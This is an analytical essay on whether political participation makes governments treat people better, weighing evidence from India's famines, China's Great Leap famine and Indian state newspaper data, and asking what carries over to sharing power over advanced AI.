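# Whether broader political participation improves governance, and what carries over to advanced AI

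## What is claimed and how it can be tested

Advocates of broader political participation claim that governments treat people better once those people have some power over them. Participation means any way people affected by a decision influence it, from answering a consultation to removing the officials who decide. Philosophers have defended versions of this claim since at least the nineteenth century, and economists and political scientists have tested it using data on famines, public spending, death rates and economic growth. The best-known case is India, which suffered great famines under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence in 1947.

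Writers on artificial intelligence now make a parallel argument. Advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most economically or militarily important work, could give a few companies or governments great power over everyone else. If rulers neglect the powerless, then spreading influence over such systems ought to protect people. The argument has three premises:

1. People who hold power tend to neglect the interests of people who have none.
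2. Giving the neglected group some power reduces the neglect.
3. Power over advanced AI resembles power over a government closely enough for the same to hold.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Governments may neglect people who lack political power, yet giving those people the vote might change little, either because poverty causes both their powerlessness and their neglect or because the power they gain is too weak to matter. Even if the vote did make governments treat them better, it may have worked only because governments needed their citizens' labour, taxes and soldiers, and automation could end that need.

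### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the claim in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He held that a person's rights and interests are safe from disregard only when that person is able and habitually willing to stand up for them.

The argument applies even when rulers mean well. Mill thought the governing classes of his day sincerely wanted to do right by British workers, and if anything were too indiscriminate in their charity. But workers had no direct part in government, and Mill asked whether Parliament ever looked at a question, even for an instant, with a working man's eyes. He doubted that a single leading member of either House saw any merit in the workers' side on strikes, although people who had studied the subject knew the workers had a serious case. Mill wrote that "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked".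 In a later chapter, he adds that rulers have to consider the wishes of people who can vote, but are usually too busy to give much thought to people they are free to ignore.

Neglect can come from ill will, ignorance or a crowded agenda, and each needs a different remedy. A good survey of workers would have shown Parliament what they thought about strikes, but it would not have given any member a reason to act on those views.

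Mill did not apply the argument fully. In the same book, he proposed denying the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and to anyone on parish relief (local poor relief). He also proposed giving extra votes to the educated. Mill, a former East India Company official, opposed self-rule for India because he thought the country was not ready for it. Yet his chapter on India contains one of the sharpest statements of the principle, that "responsibility to the governed is the greatest of all securities for good government", while responsibility to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good. British ministers answered to British voters, who knew little about India and mostly heard from English settlers there.

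That distinction carries over to AI fairly directly. A company that answers to its shareholders, or to one country's regulators, is not accountable to most of its users. In the talk *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025), who heads the Collective Intelligence Project, again gives India as an example: people there use AI models heavily, but nearly all the testing happens in a small part of the world, and Indian users have no say in how developers build or deploy the models.

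The rule about parish relief is harder to carry over to advanced AI. Mill reasoned that people who live on other people's money give up their claim to equal rights. By that reasoning, nearly everyone would lose the vote if AI took over most paid work and most people lived on payments from its owners. Mill's maxim about self-defence supports the opposite conclusion, since people in that position would have few other ways to protect themselves.

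### Better outcomes and a right to a say

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes instrumental justifications for a way of making decisions, which appeal to its results, from intrinsic ones, which appeal to values in the method itself. Mill used both, arguing that shutting people out leads to neglect and is also a "personal injustice" to them. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen also used both, arguing that taking part in politics is valuable in itself and gets people a hearing for their needs. He added a "constructive" role, in which public discussion helps people work out what their needs are.

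Some philosophers accept only the instrumental kind of argument. Richard Arneson argues that political power is power of some people over others, and that only protecting the interests or rights of the people subject to it can justify it. On that view, a distribution of power that produces worse laws can't be justified on other grounds. The opposing arguments start from liberty or equality. If people have a right to govern themselves, then within limits they have a right to govern themselves badly. Peter Singer argues that when people disagree, everyone who insists on their own plan for a shared life is in effect claiming to be dictator, and that an equal say is a fair compromise among those claims.

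Historical evidence, such as data on famines and hospital budgets, can support or weaken only the instrumental claim. If a dictatorship had better hospitals than a democracy, that would not show that people in either country had no right to vote.

The AI version of the argument also appeals both to the value of participation in itself and to its outcomes. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists political disempowerment as a harm in itself on some philosophical views. It also warns of bad outcomes, since people willing to seize power may be cruel, and rulers whose position is secure would have no incentive to keep serving anyone else. Hadshar gives these reasons some weight but calls them "more brittle" than the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. Other reasons suggest that concentrated power might be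 less harmful. AI might create so much wealth that even powerless people live well, rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason for repression, and a developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Hadshar finds the first two of these unpersuasive and leaves the effect on other AI risks open.

If people have a right to a say, there is a further question of who holds that right. A popular answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this principle as little more than a conversation starter, because "having a say" might mean a vote or merely a chance to negotiate, and because almost any decision affects almost anyone if one counts the good it could have done them. The problem is acute for AI because its reach is worldwide. The instrumental claim is easier to handle here, because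 a researcher can test it by finding out who gained influence and how they fared afterwards, without settling who deserved it.

### Reforms that arrive together

Forms of political participation have seldom arrived one at a time, and at least five need separating. Self-rule means that a country's own people make its decisions rather than a foreign power, though those people may be a small clique. The franchise is the set of people who may vote. A free press can publish what officials would prefer to hide. Representation means that members of a group sit in the offices or assemblies that make decisions. Consultation means that decision-makers ask people for their views but keep the power to decide.

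Some of these can exist without others. Switzerland had self-rule, elections and a free press for generations, but Sen notes that women there could not vote until the last decades of the twentieth century. In Mill's day, Canada and the Australian colonies ran their own internal affairs but had no say in whether Britain took them into a war. India under the Crown had no franchise but got some benefit from publicity. Mill thought Parliament's oversight was useful chiefly because it forced officials to defend themselves in public.

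Sen found that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. This finding combines several of the five, so it does not establish whether independence, elections or newspapers prevented famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen wrote of a "functioning democracy" and gave Zimbabwe as an example. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objected that a definition loose enough to include Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe looks designed to have no counterexamples. The word "functioning" lets anyone dismiss a counterexample by saying after a famine that the democracy was not functioning. A fair test requires fixing the definitions before looking at the results. Daniel also separated a government's willingness to prevent a famine from its ability to do so. Participation can plausibly make a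 government more willing, but it does much less for a state that does not control its own territory.

### Comparisons that mislead and comparisons that help

The simplest test compares a group's treatment before and after it gained power, though other changes in the same years can also affect that treatment. For example, Black Americans in the South secured many more public benefits after regaining the vote in 1965, but Congress had outlawed job discrimination the year before and was expanding anti-poverty programmes at the same time.

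A subtler error is to credit a reform with a trend that began before it. According to Mill's book, the British ruling classes had once used the law to hold wages down but had become generous towards the poor by 1861. Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867. Comparing the early nineteenth century with the 1870s would therefore make the wider franchise look responsible for a change in attitude that had begun without it. Reforms also tend to follow disasters, after which conditions usually improve whatever the government does.

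Mill saw part of the problem and compared free states with unfree ones of the same period, setting Greek cities against Persian provinces, and Holland and Switzerland against Austria. This accounts for the passage of time, but not for the possibility that trading cities were both more prosperous and more likely to become free. People can also still pick convenient cases. Sen made that complaint about those who cite Singapore and China to show that authoritarian rule produces growth, when democratic Botswana had one of the best growth records in the world.

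Researchers have four main ways to test the claim more reliably. One is a panel comparison, which follows many places over many years to see whether outcomes changed more in places that had just extended participation than in the others. This removes the effects of fixed differences between places, such as climate, and of shocks that hit every place alike. But it misleads if outcomes in the reforming places were already following a different trend.

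A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a law gives an elected council to every town with more than 5,000 inhabitants. Towns of 4,950 and 5,050 people should be similar in other respects, so a jump in school spending at the cut-off probably comes from the council.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changed participation and affected the outcome only through that change. For example, rain on election day keeps some voters at home, so comparing wet and dry districts can show the effect of turnout, provided the rain did not also affect the outcome in another way, such as by ruining the harvest. This design and the cut-off design both rely on natural experiments, in which a change affected some places or people before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

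In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which villages get the public meetings or the audits, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. This makes it the best of the four designs for isolating cause and effect, but it can test the fewest reforms, because researchers can hardly assign constitutions by lottery.

None of these can test the premise about AI directly. No country has lived under widely shared influence over advanced AI, so we can't compare countries with and without it. Sen advised examining causal processes as well as statistical connections when studying growth, and with AI we have mostly causal processes to examine. Researchers can find out why participation helped where it did, and ask whether the same cause would still operate.

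Power over advanced AI could turn out to closely resemble state power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) raises the possibility that a company, country or international project in control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would grow into something like a world government. People would then be subject to it much as they are to a state. Siddarth describes a possibility that fits this comparison less well, in which elections and markets continue as before but the important decisions are made elsewhere, so people can still vote but have less influence by voting.

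### What influence over AI can mean

Calls to "democratise AI" are common and often vague. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a review of how AI research papers use the word, found that 75% of the papers examined gave no goal for democratisation and 59% did not explain how it would happen. The goals that papers did give were mostly wider access and use.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the term. Democratising use makes AI tools available to more people. Democratising development lets more people help design and build them, for instance by publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Democratising profits shares the money that AI companies earn among more people. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about the other three, through means such as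 legislation and citizens' assemblies.

The four can conflict. A tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins, and if the public wants access to it restricted, democratic governance means restricting its use. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who hopes that the "benefits of, access to, and governance of" AI at human level or beyond will be widely shared. Those three categories are close to the ones needed to compare AI with the history of the vote.

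A decision share is a say in a collective choice about AI, such as a vote or a seat in an assembly. It corresponds to governance in the scheme of Seger and colleagues and is the closest equivalent of the right to vote. It comes in degrees, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" to mark how far an organisation has gone in sharing decisions.

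Capability access is the ability to run or modify powerful AI oneself, without needing anyone's permission. It covers most of what Seger and colleagues mean by development, but only part of what they mean by use. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights and has a computer able to run them has capability access, but someone who chats with a model on a company's servers does not, because they need the company's continued permission. Mill's maxim that people are safe in so far as they can protect themselves seems to support capability access as much as it supports the vote. The historical evidence on voting is of little use in assessing capability access, because a voter can act only together with others, while the owner of a powerful model can act alone.

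A share of benefits is money, goods or services from AI that reach people whether or not they have any say or can run the systems. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves to give away part of their profits once these passed a threshold such as 1% of world output. A hosted chatbot also counts as a share of benefits. Without a binding rule or a decision share behind it, a share of benefits can be taken away at any moment, like the liberty that Mill describes subjects holding "on sufferance" under an indulgent despot.

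Access to AI capabilities, by contrast, is hard to take back. In early 2023 Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within about a week copies were circulating publicly, so a later vote to restrict the model would have come too late.

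## India's famines before and after independence

India's last great famine struck Bengal in 1943, four years before independence. Sen wrote that famines "disappeared suddenly" once India had a multiparty democracy and a free press. The change looks less sudden over a longer period, because peacetime famines on the scale of earlier colonial ones had stopped by about 1910, under a government that Indians could not vote out of office.

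Famine here means a sudden food crisis that causes many deaths above the normal rate (excess mortality). Chronic hunger shortens lives year after year without a visible crisis, and India's record on it is much worse than its record on famine.

### Death tolls from 1876 to 1943

British India began to register deaths systematically only around 1870, so earlier famines have no reliable tolls. Estimates for the later ones vary widely.

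| Famine | Areas worst hit | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1876-78 | South, centre and west | 5.6 to 8.2 million |
| 1896-97 | The Deccan (the dry southern plateau) and wide areas beyond | 2.6 to 5.2 million |
| 1899-1900 | The Deccan and wide areas beyond | 3.0 to 4.4 million |
| 1907-08 | United Provinces, in the north | 2.1 to 3.2 million |
| 1943-44 | Bengal | about 2.1 million, with other estimates from 1.5 to 3 million or more |

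Official figures counted excess deaths only in areas the government had declared to be in famine. Later estimates compare the death rate across India with the average for the five years before, then add a correction for deaths that village watchmen failed to register. Leaving unusually bad years out of that average raises the estimate for 1896-97 from 2.6 million to 4.1 million deaths. Most victims died of disease, which spread among weakened people who crowded into relief camps or wandered in search of work, so whether to attribute a death to famine or to an epidemic is partly a matter of judgement.

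After 1908, India had no major famine for 35 years, until the Bengal famine of 1943. Crops still failed in places during those years, but few people died as a result. Since independence, drought or flood has threatened to cause famine several times. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Sen listed Bihar in the late 1960s, Maharashtra in 1971-73 and West Bengal in 1978, and credited public action with averting disaster each time.

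### Sen's claim and his account of Bengal

The more careful version of the claim, from Sen's 1999 article, is that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003), in the New York Times, quotes a bolder version from a book published the same year as Sen's article: "No famine has ever taken place" in any functioning democracy. The bolder version drops the qualifiers about size, independence and the press, and the first two matter a good deal for India. "Substantial" allows for smaller death tolls since 1947. "Independent" excludes Bengal in 1943, which might otherwise be a counterexample because the province had an elected assembly and ministry by then, though on a limited franchise.

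In 1943, Bengal was next to a war zone. Japan had taken Burma the year before, cutting off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. On military advice, officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed any boat that could carry ten people, to keep both from an invading army. They also prioritized feeding Calcutta, where up to a million workers produced more than half of India's war goods.

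Sen's economic argument is that people can starve without any overall shortage of food. A person's access to food depends on what they can grow, earn or buy, which Sen calls their entitlement. In Bengal, war spending raised some people's incomes and pushed up the price of rice, and rural labourers whose wages had not kept up could no longer afford it.

In *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*, an extract from a book on Sen, Hamilton sets out a political argument that Sen also makes. The government in Delhi had suspended the grain trade between provinces, so high prices in Bengal could not draw in rice from elsewhere in India. It bought rice in the countryside at high prices to sell cheaply in Calcutta, which raised rural prices further. For months it organised no official famine relief. Censorship and the voluntary silence of British-owned newspapers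 kept all this out of parliamentary debate, and Sen thinks no government facing public criticism could have carried on this way.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2008), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, describes a press that was only partly silenced. The authorities shut down or censored newspapers that backed the Quit India movement against British rule, but they did not ban reports of the famine. The Statesman, a leading Calcutta daily, spent months blaming traders and producers. It changed its position in July, and in August it published photographs of the starving that made headlines around the world. In mid-July, the opposition in the provincial assembly demanded that the government declare a famine. People in Bengal thus starved despite some publicity and some electoral politics.

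The province lacked rice and had no power to bring it in. H.S. Suhrawardy, the minister for food supplies, had an expert devise a gruel containing as little rice as possible. On 31 July, Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet in London for grain. The cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of wheat, which was to wait at Colombo for instructions. In September it refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. The cabinet answered to British voters, who, according to the Statesman, heard almost nothing of the famine until late September. Mill had warned of this arrangement, in which rulers are responsible to somebody other than the people they govern.

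### Whether Bengal ran short of rice

Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, a year without famine. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick attacks that figure in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020). The paper is a polemic and accuses Sen of much worse than error, but several of its objections are straightforward. Bowbrick puts the margin of error in the production statistics at 50% or more either way, which would make an 11% difference between two years meaningless. The consensus after the famine was that the main rice crop of late 1942 was about 40% below normal. If there was enough food, other people must have eaten what the victims did not, and Bowbrick calculates that some groups would have had to eat two to six times their usual amount. The historian Mark Tauger also argues that the harvest failed badly, and he blames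 much of the failure on brown spot, a fungal disease of rice.

Ó Gráda uses officials' own searches to test their firm belief that hoarding explained where the food went. In June 1943, local committees and 30,000 temporary workers looked for hidden rice across Bengal outside Calcutta and Howrah. In August, 2,850 officers searched those two cities over two days. A confidential government memorandum put the stocks found in the districts at a little over 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus to local needs, and reported practically no hoards in Calcutta. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, 43 concerned rice. Prices also stayed higher after the good harvest at the end of 1943 than they would have if merchants had been releasing large hidden stocks.

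Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal did run short of food, though nobody can establish accurately by how much, and that the province could have coped in peacetime. Normal output gave an adult man less than 2,000 calories a day, so there was little to spare. Sen's emphasis on distribution still explains where people died, which the harvest cannot. Crops fell most in western Bengal, but about 65% of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. The east normally had to buy rice from elsewhere, and black-market prices there rose to double those in Calcutta.

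The 11% figure should probably be dropped. Sen's political argument can still hold without it, because redistributing rice within Bengal might not have fed everyone in a real shortage, whereas imports could have, and this made the decision about ships matter more. But the shortage does make Bengal a poor guide to how colonial government affected famine in ordinary times. Ó Gráda suggests that wartime censorship could also weaken a democracy's protection against famine.

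### Rain and railways

Famine in India faded out between 1875 and 1919, before democracy arrived, which counts against the idea that democracy ended it. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson (2009) studied this period in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* Most farming depended on the monsoon, and British engineers were extending the railways district by district. The railways might have eased famine by bringing grain to hungry places, or worsened it, as Gandhi believed, by carrying grain away to wherever it fetched the best price.

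Nobody had a consistent measure of famine, so Burgess and Donaldson built one from a historian's catalogue of 25 famines and food shortages, itself based on colonial officials' reports. They gave each district a score for each year: 0 if the catalogue did not mention it, 1 for food scarcity, 2 for a mild famine and 3 for a severe one. These scores are ordinal, which means that they rank the cases without measuring the distance between them. A 3 is worse than a 2, but it need not be worse by as much as a 2 is worse than a 1. Burgess and Donaldson therefore used an ordered logit, a method that assumes an unobserved severity behind the scores and estimates what moves a district towards a higher category. Their model is

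severity = district effect + year effect + *a* × rain + *b* × railway + *c* × (rain × railway) + error

In this panel comparison, the district and year effects remove fixed differences between districts and shocks they share. The coefficient *a* is the effect of rain in a district without a railway, and *c* is the change in that effect once the railway arrives. The estimate of *a* was large and negative, so famine followed when the rains failed in districts without a railway. The estimate of *c* offset most of this, leaving an effect of -0.36, which Burgess and Donaldson call economically insignificant. The result held when they allowed the effect of rain to weaken gradually everywhere, in case some other improvement was responsible. They also point out that peacetime famine ended many decades before democracy came.

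The arrival of railways may have changed how readily officials reported famines. *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2012), a later version of the research, avoids this problem by using registered deaths from 1870 to 1930. Before a district had a railway, a dry year raised its death rate sharply. Afterwards, rain had almost no effect on deaths. As a check, Burgess and Donaldson looked separately at deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, which should not depend on the harvest, and found no link with rain or railways. Fevers, cholera and bowel diseases accounted for much of the pattern in total deaths.

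Prices suggest that this worked through trade. In a district without a railway, a poor monsoon meant a poor harvest and expensive food. Once traders could bring in grain from places with better rain, local prices hardly responded to local rainfall. Farmers' money incomes came to depend more on the weather, because a farmer with half a crop could no longer sell it at famine prices, but on average cheaper food more than made up for this. That average is per unit of land, so it is weak evidence about landless labourers, who were often the first to starve. Death rates are better evidence about them. Railways may also have helped by carrying people out and official relief in, and the data cannot separate these effects from those of trade.

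Railways protect people from famine only if grain is allowed to travel on them. In 1943 many of Bengal's trains were diverted to the war effort, and neighbouring provinces restricted exports. Bengal was supposed to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942, but it received 44,000 in the first seven months.

### Famine Codes and colonial responsibility

The colonial government also learned to organise relief. After the famine of 1876-78, a commission drafted a Famine Code in 1880, and each province adapted it. When a harvest failed, local officials opened small "test works" that offered hard labour for a bare subsistence wage. If many people came, officials took this as proof of real distress and could declare a famine and open large public works. They gave cash or cooked food to people who could not work, and reduced land taxes. The tests kept costs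 down but delayed help until people were desperate. The codes did not prevent the disasters of 1896-1900, after which two more commissions revised them.

In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2016) blames Indian famines mostly on geography and the state's limited abilities. Tax revenue was only about 3% of national income in 1931, and much of it went to the army. Revenue officers could visit a few dozen villages at most, and often discovered a famine months late, when emaciated people began leaving their home districts. According to Roy, the state got better at detecting famines as it gathered statistics and learned to forecast the monsoon. In a shorter piece, *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, Roy adds that 1877 was the driest year in more than a century of records, with rainfall 30% below average.

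Roy's main argument against blaming colonial rule is that the turning point came while India was still a colony, around 1915 on his reading of the population figures. He concludes that neither colonialism nor its end can explain why famines stopped. He says a good theory has to explain both why famines occurred and why they disappeared with a single variable. That standard is too strict, because bad policy can make droughts deadly and railways can later make them survivable, with no change in who rules. Roy also says that relief was effective in 1907-08, which is hard to reconcile with more than two million excess deaths.

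Roy was disputing the work of the researchers Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, who reply in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*. They estimate that India suffered between 50 and 165 million excess deaths from 1881 to 1920 and attribute them to colonial policy, including tariffs that damaged Indian manufacturing and heavy exports of food. Roy had said that famine spared the north, which Britain also ruled, but Sullivan and Hickel reply that over 1.2 million people died in the northern provinces in 1877 alone. They also argue that a government that learned from famines may still have caused them.

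Their total is not comparable with the famine tolls above because it covers every death above an assumed normal rate, including deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic. The choice of that rate produces the threefold range. The two sides also disagree about exports. Sullivan and Hickel say Britain shipped out record quantities of grain during the late Victorian famines, while Roy cites work by the economist Martin Ravallion that found exports fell after bad harvests. Resolving that disagreement would not settle whether a government accountable to Indians would have acted sooner. The codes show that an unaccountable government could build a relief system, though it took millions of deaths to prompt it to do so.

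### What else changed around 1947

Several other changes could account for the absence of great famines since independence. The wartime conditions that had turned a bad harvest in Bengal into a catastrophe ended in 1945. Partition put eastern Bengal, where most of the victims had lived, in Pakistan. That region later became Bangladesh, which had a famine in 1974. India adopted universal suffrage with its constitution of 1950. It imported large amounts of American grain in the 1950s and 1960s, and higher-yielding crops then let the government build up reserves. Food available per person barely rose, since much of the extra output replaced imports or went into storage, but a government can distribute stored grain when the rains fail.

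Famine has also become rarer well beyond India. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, notes that where crop failure is the main threat, some mix of public action, trade and food aid now usually limits the deaths. An undemocratic India would also have benefited from some of this. A few more decades without a major famine would not have been surprising under any peacetime government, because colonial India had already gone 35 years without one. The record since 1947 is more impressive, covering nearly 80 years and several severe droughts, but it continues an improvement that began much earlier.

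Ó Gráda has argued that the 1973 drought in Maharashtra was a famine that killed 130,000 people, as Burgess and Donaldson note. Sen cites the same drought as one that a poor democracy got through without famine. If Ó Gráda is right, Sen's bolder claim, that famines never happen in functioning democracies, is false unless one denies that India was a functioning democracy. His claim about "substantial" famines could still be true, since the toll was about a sixteenth of Bengal's, though Sen never says how many deaths make a famine substantial.

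Independence alone does not prevent famine. Sen lists famines in Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan and North Korea, all of which were independent at the time. The worst famine was in China, which was also independent and had a government committed to ending hunger.

### China's famine and India's ordinary deaths

China's famine of 1958-61 followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly. Sen estimates that nearly 30 million people died. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million. In *Republic Hunger*, the economist Utsa Patnaik says the figure of 30 million has no scholarly basis, but she agrees that the state kept taking as much grain from the villages after output had collapsed.

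In an earlier draft, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) found that food output in 1959 was only 13% below the previous year's and almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. They also found that death rates were higher in rural regions that grew more food per person, the reverse of normal years.

They trace this to the way the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota from the harvest they expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quota after the actual harvest. Suppose planners expect 400 kg of grain per person in a fertile region and 250 kg in a poor one, and set quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg, which would leave each region with 200 kg per person. If both harvests are a quarter smaller than expected, the fertile region grows 300 kg and keeps 100, while the poor region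 grows about 188 and keeps 138, so people in the fertile region starve first.

A rule like that can kill people without anyone intending it, but somebody has to notice the harm and change the rule. In Sen's account, which Hamilton summarises, local officials competed to report success and no collective farm wanted to admit failure, so the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. China also had no opposition or free press to punish the government for persisting, and the government kept its policies for three years. Democracy might have helped with both problems, but the comparison with India cannot show that it would have, because India never attempted anything like the Great Leap.

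Jean Drèze and Sen found that although India avoided famine, its death rate in normal years stayed far above China's. In a country of 700 million people, roughly India's population around 1980, four extra deaths a year per thousand would come to 2.8 million a year. Within 11 years, the total would exceed Sen's toll for the Great Leap famine. Sen also reported in the New York Review that India's life expectancy rose from 33 years to 52 after independence. According to Sullivan and Hickel, India's average death rate from 1921 to 1950, mostly before independence, was higher than China's during its famine.

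Hunger still kills people in India, even though they have a legal right to food. The magazine FiftyTwo reports that at least 30 people may have starved to death in the state of Jharkhand between 2017 and May 2020. One was an 11-year-old girl who had eaten nothing for eight days after local officials cancelled her family's rations. Sen himself calls famine the easiest case for the benefits of democracy. Famine is sudden and visible, and a government can usually stop it with a temporary programme of paid work. Reducing chronic undernutrition takes years of spending on clinics, schools and clean water, and its deaths are spread over time, so no single week's toll makes the news.

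Peacetime famine in India had stopped by about 1910, so elections were not necessary to end it. A partly free press and a provincial ministry were not enough to prevent famine in Bengal when the people who controlled the ships answered to voters elsewhere. Too much else changed within a few years of 1947 to tell from India's history how much elections and newspapers have helped prevent famine since then. A better test would compare places under the same national constitution, as Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess did with disaster relief in India's states.

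## How a free press and elections make governments act

Indian states share a national constitution and relief rules derived from the colonial Famine Codes, but their newspaper readership and electoral competition vary widely. Between 1958 and 1992, newspapers sold about 15 copies a day for every 100 people in Kerala and fewer than 2 in Orissa. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, used these differences to test whether publicity and elections make governments act. They first modeled why a politician who cares only about staying in office would help people in a disaster.

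### From a disaster to a vote

The model divides citizens into vulnerable people, who may need the government's help in a drought or flood, and everyone else, who votes on ideology. When a disaster hits some of the vulnerable people, the incumbent decides how much effort to put into helping them. The incumbent would rather avoid the effort, and voters can't observe it directly. People caught in the disaster may notice help arriving or read about it, but other vulnerable people can learn of it only from the media.

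In the election that follows, voters care about past help because it is evidence of what type of politician the incumbent is. Altruists always help, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists help if it improves their chances of re-election. No politician faces voters again after this election, so only altruists will help in the second term. Suppose that 20% of politicians are altruists, 30% are selfish and 50% are opportunists who have decided to help. A voter who learns that the incumbent helped can rule out the selfish type, which raises the chance that the incumbent is an altruist to 20 in 70, or 29%, compared with 20% for an unknown challenger. Informed vulnerable citizens therefore vote for the incumbent, so helping improves an opportunist's chances of re-election.

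The incumbent wins if

γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½

Here *s* is the share of vulnerable people who have learned of the effort, and *v* is the share of everyone else who support the incumbent for ideological reasons. *v* is uncertain and equally likely to take any value between *a* and 2*b* − *a*. Vulnerable people who haven't heard of the effort don't vote. Because the incumbent still needs the votes of half the whole electorate, their abstaining has the same effect as voting against the incumbent.

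An opportunist adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains in expected benefit from re-election:

γσ / [2(*b* − *a*)(1 − γ)] × [β*p*ₑ + (1 − β)*q*ₑ] × Ω = 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Vulnerable share of the population | 0.4 |
| σ | Turnout among vulnerable people who know of the effort | 0.6 |
| *a* | Lowest possible ideological support for the incumbent | 0.45 |
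| *b* | Average ideological support for the incumbent | 0.65 |
| β | Share of vulnerable people whom the shock hits | Drops out |
| *p*ₑ, *q*ₑ | Extra share who learn of the effort when it rises slightly, among those hit (*p*ₑ) and the other vulnerable people (*q*ₑ) | Both *m*/(2√*e*) |
| Ω | Value of holding office | 1 |
| *m* | Reach of the media, which raises *p*ₑ and *q*ₑ | 1, then 0.5 |
| *e* | The incumbent's effort | To be found |

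The second bracket is the increase in the share of vulnerable people who hear about the government's effort when that effort rises slightly. The fraction in front converts that increase into a better chance of winning, and Ω is the value of winning. Effort therefore rises with media reach, turnout and the number of vulnerable people.

Besley and Burgess also predict more effort when the incumbent has a smaller built-in advantage, meaning a lower *b*. But only the gap between *b* and *a* appears in the condition, so moving both by the same amount would change nothing. Effort depends on how likely a few extra votes are to decide the election. An incumbent who is certain to win or lose makes no effort, however good the newspapers are.

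For example, suppose the same share of vulnerable people, *m*√*e*, learns of the effort whether or not the disaster hit them. With the values in the table, the fraction equals 0.24/0.24, or 1, and the condition becomes *m*/(2√*e*) = 1. The best effort is then *m*²/4.

With full media reach (*m* = 1), effort is 0.25 and half of vulnerable people hear about it. To win re-election, the incumbent then needs support from about 63% of everyone else. That support could fall anywhere between 45% and 85%, so the chance of re-election is about 54%. With half the reach (*m* = 0.5), effort falls to 0.0625, only one in eight vulnerable people hears about it, and the incumbent needs support from 78% of everyone else. The chance of re-election drops to about 17%.

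Halving the reach of the media cuts help by three quarters, even though everyone can still vote. Each unit of effort wins fewer votes, so the incumbent does less, which leaves less for people to hear about. The exact size of the fall depends on the square root, which is assumed for convenience.

### Evidence from sixteen states

Besley and Burgess used a panel comparison, with the same structure as Burgess and Donaldson's study of railways, to test whether a given shock produces a bigger government response where newspaper circulation is higher. They looked at two kinds of response. State governments supplied more grain through the public distribution system when harvests were poor, and they spent more on disaster relief when floods damaged crops.

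Both responses were stronger where people bought more newspapers. In states with median circulation, a 10% fall in food output was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In states at the 75th percentile, the rise was 2.28%.

These are small amounts of food. The average state grew about 218 kg of grain per person a year and distributed about 20 kg. At those averages, a 10% fall in output means almost 22 kg less grain per person, and a 2.28% rise in distribution replaces less than half a kilogram of that. Private trade, public works and other relief may have filled more of the gap, but the study measures what governments did and has no data on deaths or hunger.

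States with higher circulation also distributed more food in general. Besley and Burgess write that 1% more circulation goes with 2.4% more food distribution, but that seems too high. Their coefficient and sample averages give about 0.26%, so the 2.4% figure probably describes a 10% rise in circulation.

A state's income and its share of central tax revenue made no clear difference to either kind of help. Electoral conditions did, though less consistently than newspapers. Governments responded more strongly to floods after elections with higher turnout, but the estimate for food was too imprecise to be conclusive. They responded more strongly to poor harvests when parties competed more closely, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern for floods. Governments distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them, but did not respond more strongly to shocks in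 those years.

Newspaper circulation could be a marker for something else, such as education, that also makes governments work better. To check this, Besley and Burgess separated papers in English and Hindi, which had a wider national reach, from those in regional languages such as Malayalam and Bengali. Only regional-language circulation had a statistically clear link with the response to shocks. That fits the model, because regional papers are more likely to report a local crop failure and poor people are more likely to be able to read them. If a general rise in education explained the link, English and Hindi circulation should have shown it too.

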